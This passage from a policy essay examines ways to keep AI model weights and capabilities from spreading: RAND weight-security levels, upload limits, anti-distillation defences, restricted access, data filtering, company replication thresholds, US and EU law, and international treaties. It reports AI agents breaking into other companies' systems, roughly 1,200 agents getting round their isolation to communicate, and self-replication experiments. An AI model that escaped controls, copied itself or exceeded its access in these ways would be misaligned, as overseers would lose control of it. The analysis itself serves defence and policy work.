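These incidents partly address O'Reilly's objection that self-replication experiments use unrealistically soft targets, because nobody had set up the victims' systems for a test. They are much weaker evidence that models copy themselves. A malicious package running on 15 machines does not show that a model ran on them, and an intrusion does not show that any weights were moved. Investigators would have to find the model's weights or a working copy on a machine outside the test to confirm self-replication, and none of the findings described here includes either.

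## What developers can do before a model leaves their hands

No investigator has reported that the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 took any weights with them. As far as outsiders know, the strongest closed models are still on their developers' servers. Developers can take several measures to keep them there, but few block more than one or two of the routes out. Encrypting a weights file, for example, doesn't stop a customer from training a student model on the original model's answers.

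### Five levels of security for weights

A common yardstick for security is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
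|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs and untargeted attacks | multifactor login, access logs | none specified |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies | none specified |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state hacking groups | isolated storage, hardware that keeps weights encrypted during use | 4 |
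| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | storage with no network connection, except for models in use | 8 |

Costs rise steeply with each level, and SL4 requires large sacrifices in productivity and convenience. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The first revision of a detailed standard for SL5, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

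The levels are based on expert judgement rather than on attacks against protected data centres, and the experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND also points out that securing one copy of the weights well is useless if a less protected copy exists elsewhere. A company that quantizes and prunes its models creates many copies and has to protect each of them.

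OpenAI and Anthropic describe their security in other terms, so they are hard to place on this scale. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest risk level for hacking in its internal rules. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company responded with isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger encryption of weights and more monitoring. It also paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. This description fits several levels, since RAND's measures include some encryption of weights even at SL1. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 rules, asks OpenAI to say which attackers it expects to withstand and to plan for SL5.

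Anthropic requires models with certain dangerous capabilities to meet its "ASL-3" security standard. Since May 2025, the standard has explicitly excluded protection against sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state, according to the version history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore aims for less protection against insiders than SL3 does. The controls Anthropic planned in 2024 include temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, and fake weights to bait intruders.

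A developer can make model weights harder to steal by capping the data that leaves its servers, because the weights are very large files. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* gives a guess of 60% for the chance that this is a useful line of defence. Research from 2026 found that compression can weaken this protection. A cap also protects a developer's own small models less, because the files are smaller and the models usually answer many more requests. RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes and will keep growing, so its security levels fit compact copies less well.

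Know-how is even harder to guard than weights, because it is spread across code, messages, experiments and people's memories and can't be locked up in one place. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels for it and counts 44 ways it can leak, including a short conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen.

### Keeping agents away from the weights

An AI agent that works with an employee's permissions is in much the same position as an insider. Measures against dishonest employees, such as temporary access and a second person's approval, could therefore also stop a model from copying itself out. But an agent that quantizes or prunes a model to make it smaller needs some way to work on its weights. In 2024, Anthropic planned tools that would let staff do research without direct access to weights. Agents could use similar tools, but the tools would have to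 prevent them from reading out the weights piece by piece.

OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes (isolated environments) for research, training without live internet access, and close monitoring of models that staff use internally. The company concedes that its requirements slow releases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring takes about 20% additional compute. That is a considerable amount for a company short of processors, and a competitor that skips the monitoring has more compute left for training.

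Isolation failed badly in the July attack, when about 1,200 supposedly separate agents found a way to communicate. The attack doesn't show whether the new controls would have prevented this. Testing them properly would mean giving capable agents a strong reason to get out and seeing whether they succeed.

### Making distillation harder

Developers can't keep a model's answers secret from the customers who pay for them, but they can try to stop distillers from opening accounts, detect those who do, or make the answers less useful for training.

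Hiding the written reasoning prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer. The protection also depends on details of the service, as the extraction of encrypted reasoning showed, though the companies seem to have closed that gap after researchers reported it.

Identity checks make accounts more expensive to obtain. Anthropic has tightened them for the types of account that distillers abused most often, which are those for education, security research programmes and start-ups. Much of the inconvenience therefore falls on students and small companies. The checks work poorly against resellers with thousands of accounts. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

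Traffic detection looks for patterns across many requests, because a single request may look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate.

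If distillers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose that 1,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of honest accounts. It will flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so 91% of the flagged accounts will be honest. A developer can reduce this share by requiring several signs of distillation before flagging an account, but will then miss more distillers.

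Distillers spread their requests across companies and cloud services, so each company sees only part of a campaign. This is why Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and why the agencies recommend the same. Sharing also matters because one company's good defences may only drive distillers to a competitor, as when Z.ai allegedly turned from Claude to another American model for its hacking solutions.

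The public record does not show that these measures have stopped large-scale distillation. Anthropic described its defences in February 2026, but it reported far more exchanges for the following May to July than for the earlier campaigns. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and there might have been even more exchanges without any defences. Still, a developer that detects a campaign after millions of exchanges cannot recover the answers its model has already given.

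### Answers that teach a student badly

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Customers suspected by mistake may never find out that their answers are slightly worse, and so may never complain as they could if their accounts were closed. In the example above, most of the people receiving altered answers would be honest customers.

According to the agencies, the Chinese companies distilling models test the quality of the answers they collect and automatically switch to another route when one is blocked. Obviously wrong answers would therefore not fool them for long, so a developer trying to hinder distillation has to give them answers that look good but train a model poorly.

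Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tested one way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Their method changes how the teacher picks each token:

probability of token ∝ exp( log p_T(token) / τ + λ · Δ(token) )

Here p_T is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ is a temperature like the one in ordinary distillation, and λ sets how strongly the method interferes. Δ estimates how much a student would be harmed by learning the token. To calculate it, the researchers use a small stand-in for the student, because they don't know which student the distiller will train. They nudge the stand-in's weights by a small step ε in the direction that makes it worse at the task, and compare its probabilities before and after:

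Δ(token) = ( log p_after(token) − log p_before(token) ) / ε

A token that becomes more probable as the stand-in gets worse has a positive Δ. Training on that token makes a student worse in roughly the same way, so the teacher picks such tokens more often. The teacher answers normally when λ = 0.

On mathematics problems, student models trained on these answers did considerably worse than those trained on ordinary answers from an equally accurate teacher. Raising λ strengthens the protection but makes the teacher less accurate, so honest users get worse answers. The experiments used small models, and the method mainly spoils written reasoning, which the leading companies already hide. A distiller could also have another model rewrite the reasoning before training on it, though this would add to the cost.

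### How much time does restricted access buy?

A developer can also limit who uses a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September but reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

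Restricted access gives distillers fewer chances to collect answers and keeps ordinary criminals from using the model. It also prevents leaks like that of Miqu, whose weights were leaked by an employee of a Mistral customer, as long as the selected organizations use the model on the developer's servers. But restricting access doesn't prevent theft of the weights from the developer, and neither does withholding a model entirely, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-6.1 Astra. The main drawback of restricted access is that defenders outside the selected group have to secure their systems without the best tool for finding flaws.

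The restriction stops being useful once others can get a similar model. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking abilities also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have reached its level between August and November 2026. Catching up probably took longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

A competitor can end the advantage much sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also brought a large jump in the same month. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year, which Anthropic's restriction could not prevent. Developers also have commercial reasons to make restricted abilities available. On 5 November, two months after Astra's release, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity agents, on its *Safety* page.

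On these figures, a restriction causes a delay of months rather than years. That can be enough time to find and fix a particular flaw in a program, provided users install the fix, but not enough for dangers that take years to defend against.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

None of the measures above will help once a developer publishes a model's weights, so the developer can only make the model itself less dangerous before release. Refusal training and most unlearning methods are easy to reverse, as described earlier. Another option is to remove hazardous text from the training data so that the model never learns it.

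In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a list of suspicious terms to find training documents that might contain knowledge useful for biological weapons, then used a small language model to select which of these to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

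The filtered models knew little about the removed subject, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. This is the best evidence for any measure that has to survive the release of the weights.

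The protection has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a search tool or a folder of documents can supply some of what filtering removed. An attacker with more text and compute than the researchers used might also be able to train the removed knowledge back in. The tests measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, and the models were much smaller than the best open-weight models of 2026. Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it does nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

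Filtering training data works better for some dangers than others. Knowledge about particular pathogens appears in a fairly small set of texts that most users don't need. Finding flaws in software draws on ordinary programming, so removing everything useful for attacks would also make the model worse at writing and repairing code. And if Anthropic is right that student models can gain dangerous biological abilities from a strong model's answers on other subjects, an outsider might undo part of the filtering through distillation.

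### Do the companies' own rules cover replication?

Developers have written rules that set the level of capability at which they must add safeguards or stop. Air and colleagues at Palisade state that autonomous replication no longer triggers safeguards under the rules of Anthropic or OpenAI.

Under OpenAI's earlier rules, replication was part of a category called "Model Autonomy". The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved it to a list of "Research Categories", which the company studies but which have no thresholds of their own. OpenAI says this is because it doesn't yet understand well enough how replication would lead to severe harm. To get thresholds, a risk must meet five criteria: the path to severe harm is plausible, evaluators can measure the capability, the harm is severe, the harm is new, and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

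However, OpenAI's definition of replication leaves out harm that relies on abilities with their own thresholds, such as hacking, so a model that spreads by breaking into well-protected computers could still trigger safeguards under the hacking rules. Air and colleagues' models broke into deliberately weak servers, so their success alone would not meet a threshold that refers to reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also defines "loss of control" to include a model evading its developer's controls, which would cover an escape.

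Air and colleagues describe three stages in Anthropic's treatment of replication. It was originally a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 it became a "checkpoint", which does not require those safeguards, and in February 2026 it disappeared from the ASL-3 thresholds. The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* supports their account of the 2024 change. It found only a bracketed note that replication may deserve attention, and objected that the rules no longer dealt with models stealing their own weights. Anthropic's version history doesn't mention replication, so it gives no reason for dropping it. Its entries on autonomy are mostly about AI research.

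OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for AI research. OpenAI must add security controls when a model helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. If a model can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic uses a threshold at which AI compresses two years of past progress in capabilities into one. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling out that the model had reached it had become difficult and more subjective than it would like.

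These thresholds measure how much an AI system speeds up research, not what happens to the models it trains. An agent that produces a small but dangerous model could remain well below them, because copying an existing capability into a smaller model doesn't advance the state of the art. If a developer releases a model trained by its agents, the developer's usual tests for dangerous capabilities should still apply. But the developer's rules don't bind a customer who uses the same agents to train or compress an open-weight model.

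The companies also write these rules and judge their own compliance. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that some experts thought OpenAI's existing rules required it to pause work after the attack on Hugging Face. By 18 August, less than four weeks after that report, OpenAI was rewriting those rules.

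## What laws and international agreements can restrict

A law is harder to change than a company's rules, and it binds companies that would rather not follow it. Governments can regulate the chips that train and run models, the compute used in a training run, the weights file, access to a hosted model, or the publication of weights. Lawmakers designed most of these rules for large models, which need thousands of processors and come from a few well-known companies. Almost anyone can make a compact copy, which may need only one graphics card.

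The United States has tried or proposed most of these approaches. On 4 December 2026, its main measures stood as follows:

| Measure | What it regulates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | exports of chips and closed weights | never enforced, mostly removed on 19 November 2026 |
| Licensing policy for chip sales to China (January 2026) | exports of certain chips | in force, case-by-case review |
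| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | chips that foreign data centres rent out | in force since 19 November, open to comment until 19 January 2027 |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | chips and chipmaking tools | cleared for the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | distillation by foreign companies | proposed |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | voluntary standards against distillation | proposed |
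| China FIREWALL Act | federal use of Chinese models | proposed |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | military use of Chinese models and their derivatives | proposed |

### The export rule on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to send certain model weights abroad. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), it covered only some advanced closed-weight models. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and the rule exempted published weights.

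Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. BIS instead told its officials not to enforce them and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Eighteen months later, BIS formally deleted most of the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the deletion included the export category for model weights.

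The rule would have done little to restrict compact copies. A quantized copy of a covered model would presumably have needed a licence too, because rounding a model's weights doesn't change how much compute went into training it. But a student distilled from the same model would usually have fallen far below the threshold. Export licensing also doesn't stop theft. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime, and Toner told the Senate about Linwei Ding, a former Google employee whose conviction for economic espionage in January 2026 was the first in a case involving AI. Ding had taken the material in 2022 and 2023. A conviction years later may deter other thieves, but it doesn't recover what was stolen.

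### Chips and rented computing power

Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical goods made in a small number of factories. The United States both loosened and tightened its policy on them in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200, the most advanced chip it could sell in China.

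The November rule covers companies that rent chips instead of buying them. Chinese developers could use restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia without importing any. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit. BIS also holds that an older rule already requires a licence if such a company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

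A company that stays just below the limit can still do a lot with small models. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. If training uses 40% of that, 757 of them manage

757 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Training a student model with 27 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of a teacher's answers, the amount Epoch AI estimated for MiniMax's campaign, therefore takes about 1.6 × 10²² operations. The 757 processors would finish this in about 15 hours, but would need more than a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The rule can therefore slow the training of large models, but it hardly affects distillation into small ones and doesn't affect people who run the resulting model on a gaming card.

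The rule also has weaknesses unrelated to model size. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it, because the bureau had earlier supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, and Congress never passed it.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to Congress's annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and stronger chips to China, and would restrict remote access. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described it as permanent. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable,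 and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools.

The best argument that chip controls slow the spread of capable models is that Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and with fewer chips they would probably publish weaker ones or publish them later. But a shortage also gives them a reason to make their models more efficient. A report by the House China committee, quoted in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, says that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot have prioritized lightweight models that need less compute. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

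### Bills against distillation

In April 2026, the White House promised to act against foreign companies that exploit American models, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, proposed in the House that month, would have the government identify companies in China and Russia that copy American models through improper queries. The government would then have to consider adding them to the Entity List, an export blacklist, or imposing financial sanctions on them. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still calling for Congress to pass the bill. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

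A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would ask the government's standards institute, NIST, to write voluntary guidance for developers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the ordinary sharing on which open models depend. This is difficult because both use the same technique and differ in who is using it and whether the developer allows it.

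Blacklisting could hurt a company that needs American chips or cloud services. It would do less to block access to American models, which the accused companies allegedly already reach through resellers and intermediaries. It also cannot undo distillation once the student model's weights have been published. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. It also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, thought companies' own technical defences could reduce the need for government action. Anthropic said that month that its new defences had reduced by 90 to 99% the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract.

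Toner supports action against distillation but warned the Senate against measures that address only distillation. She thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and is unsure how well anyone can defend against it. A narrow law could restrict how American companies sell their products, or lead them to move staff from detecting cyberattacks to detecting distillation. Such a law also would not have prevented the other losses she lists. In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about its methods. In 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers.

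Most of her recommendations therefore apply to several routes at once. The Justice Department should assure AI companies that they can share information about attacks without breaking antitrust law, because their lawyers advise them to limit it. Companies also need to know how closely the law lets them vet and monitor employees with access to secrets. This would help against people who steal weights or know-how as well as against distillers.

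Toner also wants developers to disclose how far AI has automated their research. None of the measures in the table requires this. Lau and colleagues cite a report that one member of Congress is redrafting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Such a rule would give governments earlier warning that compression is speeding up, but it would not apply to customers who use the same AI systems to shrink open-weight models.

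### American policy on open weights

No American federal rule requires a licence to publish model weights. In 2024, a Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring open-weight models for risks rather than restricting them, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages developers to release more of them.

Recent proposals would restrict which models the government itself uses. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models and software that relies on them. Section 1651 would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies. It would also cover "derivative models", defined as those substantially derived from the banned models by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. Zhou notes that this is meant to stop suppliers from renaming or lightly modifying a banned model.

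That definition describes compact copies more precisely than the other American measures do. It would be fairly easy to apply to a quantized model, whose weights still resemble the original's. A student model trained on a Chinese model's answers is much harder to identify, and a supplier may not know where all of the student's training data came from. The rule would bind only the Defense Department and its suppliers, so other companies and criminals could continue to use the same models.

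### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model on the European market, including companies based elsewhere. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of freely licensed open-weight models are exempt from most of the documentation but not from the other two duties.

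Providers of models with "systemic risk", whether open or closed, have stricter duties. They must test the models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users.

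The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall can end official distribution of an open-weight model, but it can't delete the copies people already have.

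Under the guidelines, people who modify someone else's model become its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Quantization and ordinary fine-tuning use far less.

Whether a distilled model reaches the Act's compute threshold can depend on how much of the teacher's compute counts. Recital 111, which explains how to interpret the threshold, includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, so running the teacher to write training examples counts towards the student's total. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher. Its list is only a set of examples, so the Commission could argue that this compute counts too, but the natural reading leaves it out. An outsider who distills a closed model usually couldn't calculate the teacher's training compute anyway, because developers rarely publish it.

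Take the earlier made-up teacher, with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Somebody has it write 100 billion tokens and uses them to train an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, which its developer had already trained on 30 trillion tokens:

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the open-weight model | 6 × 27 billion × 30 trillion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
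| Running the teacher | 2 × 400 billion × 100 billion | 8 × 10²² |
| Training the student on the answers | 6 × 27 billion × 100 billion | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Student's total | | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 400 billion × 10 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

The teacher is well over the 10²⁵ threshold, while the student reaches only half of it. If the teacher's training counted, the student's total would be 2.9 × 10²⁵, and the strict duties would presumably apply. The distiller's two steps add only 2% to the compute of the original open-weight model, so under the guidelines the distiller does not become the provider of a new model. The Commission could still designate the student, but it would first have to learn that the model exists and test it.

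### Why compute thresholds cover less over time

Better training methods have a similar effect without distillation. At the threefold yearly rate of progress discussed earlier, after about ten months developers could train a model from scratch that matches the teacher in this example, using less than 10²⁵ operations. At the tenfold rate, that would be possible in less than five months.

A growing number of large models exceed any fixed threshold for training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528. These figures count a base model and all the versions made from it as one model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 therefore count once, although R1 gained its reasoning ability from further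 training after V3.

Raising the compute threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable but excludes more of the small models that are capable, while lowering it brings in many ordinary models. When Epoch AI made its projection, at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10²³ operations, and it considered fewer than half of them notable.

Compute thresholds are still useful for identifying models that might be the first to show a new danger, because developers can estimate compute before training starts and the largest models usually gain new capabilities first. They work poorly for identifying the smaller copies that follow, so a regulator would have to test what those models can do, and someone would have to submit them for testing.

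### Two proposals for international agreements

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose treating dangerous AI somewhat like nuclear material. Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under their nonproliferation proposal, governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and make sure that developers' safeguards prevent misuse. The goal is to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, not to stop the great powers from developing AI. A separate part of the strategy relies on deterrence between those powers.

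This proposal could make it harder to steal a frontier model or run thousands of copies of one. But developers would keep reducing the compute each capability needs, so rogue actors would need fewer of the chips that governments track. The nuclear analogy also fails for published weights, because anyone can copy a file, while a country that wants more enriched uranium has to produce or buy it.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict the research as well. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. An international body could lower these thresholds. The treaty would also prohibit research that makes AI more capable or efficient in ways that could undermine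 the limits.

Of the measures considered here, only this one directly addresses both cheaper AI and the spread of copies, but it would still leave a gap. Sixteen H100s at the same 40% rate could train the 27-billion-parameter student on its 100 billion tokens in about a month. That run would fall within the monitored range, but inspectors might not notice it because the hardware would be just small enough to stay outside a monitored facility.

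The ban on research would be harder to enforce than the limits on chips. Improving quantization also saves electricity and makes ordinary products cheaper, so many of the engineers who do this work would resent the ban. Some of the ideas are short enough to pass on in conversation. AI agents make enforcement harder still. Li and colleagues' agent searched for a quantization recipe in 64 processor-hours, equivalent to a working day on one eight-processor server. A treaty could stop large companies from funding and publishing such work, which would slow progress considerably, but it could not reliably prevent small groups from continuing.

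Either proposal would need China's support. The Chinese government promotes open-source AI internationally, and in September 2026 it threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used accusations of distillation to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). After President Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and further talks on AI. The channel could carry a warning about a stolen or self-spreading model, but it does not require either country to keep any model weights private.

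### The case against restricting open release

Many people object to restrictions on publishing weights even if they accept that some models are dangerous. One reason is that restrictions could reduce competition. A small company can build a product on an open-weight model without paying for every request or fearing that its supplier will cut it off. If the law makes publication difficult, customers have to buy from a few closed developers, some of which lobby for restrictions. American rules could also leave the open-weight market to Chinese companies just as American ones are entering it. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model in October.

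A rule limited to models that fail tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would not affect most of this market. Competition gives developers too little reason to hold back a dangerous model, because they and their customers gain from competition while other people bear much of the harm from misuse. Deciding which models are too dangerous would be difficult, however, and the tests would cost a small developer a larger share of its income than they would cost OpenAI.

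Independent researchers need weights too. The Fudan and Palisade groups could not have tested whether models copy themselves without models that could be copied. Researchers also need weights to measure what compression destroys and to test whether unlearning lasts. If they had no access to weights, the public would have to rely on companies' accounts of their own products. Developers or governments could give selected researchers secure access instead of publishing the weights, and many questions can be answered with older models that are already public. But a company that chooses its own examiners can exclude its critics, so a law that restricts publication should also guarantee access for independent researchers.

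Open weights protect privacy because a hospital or a journalist can run a model without sending confidential text to anyone, whereas closed developers have to analyse their customers' requests to detect distillation and other misuse. Holding back a more dangerous successor does not require withdrawing existing small models, which are already good enough for many private uses. This argument becomes less convincing over time, because people with confidential work would have to choose between privacy and the best available model.

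The most serious objection is that if only a few companies and governments have the strongest AI, they could use it to dominate markets, monitor citizens or hold on to office, and AI systems that do research could extend their lead. Widely available weights give everyone else some independence, but a person with one graphics card remains far weaker than a company with a million processors. Outside audits, competition law and publicly funded computing power would address the imbalance more directly, but they all depend on governments, and some governments would be among those abusing the power. Open weights offer limited protection that doesn't depend on governments behaving well.

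One country's rules may do little to restrict models no better than those already available. If the United States banned the release of capable open-weight models, people could still download Chinese ones of similar strength, and copies of American models would remain on servers abroad. A national rule against publishing the strongest closed models could achieve more, because nobody can download an equivalent yet. It could delay the spread of their capabilities until a foreign developer catches up, which would take months, judging by recent lags. Only an agreement that includes both the United States and China could delay it for much longer.

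## What can be done after copies have spread

Once copies of a dangerous model are on machines its developer doesn't control, the response depends on whether anyone is directing them. Police can arrest a criminal who uses a leaked model, and governments can sanction a company that sells access to one. If a model has copied itself to hacked servers and no person directs it, there is nobody to arrest or sanction. Officials may not know at first whether anyone is directing the copies. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acted as senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack.

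### Adaptation buffers

Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* deals with people who misuse models. Toner calls the time between a frontier model gaining a capability and that capability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Frontier models need ever larger computing clusters, which governments can monitor. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so containing it means monitoring more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land because the soil contains traces of it. Actual nuclear controls took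 decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes what success they had to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

To prepare for cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building the newest AI capabilities into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

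Governments and developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying open releases, or start using it earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities better. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for helping novices create known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this. Epoch AI used general tests to measure a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on gaming cards. If the same lag applied to biology, that buffer has since run out, but general tests may be a poor guide to biology.

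Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, is an attempt to use a buffer for cyber defence. The share of machines that had the fix for a flaw before an open-weight model could exploit it would be a better measure of success than the number of flaws the participating organizations found, because a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox before users had the fixes. The useful part of a buffer is therefore the lag minus the time it takes to distribute fixes, and no buffer is long enough to protect devices whose makers never update them.

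Governments could create buffers by reviewing powerful models before release. According to a commentary in Lawfare, some form of review will probably be necessary, but an arbitrary process with unclear rules probably wouldn't reliably improve safety. The commentary also notes that release rules don't cover what companies do with their models internally.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

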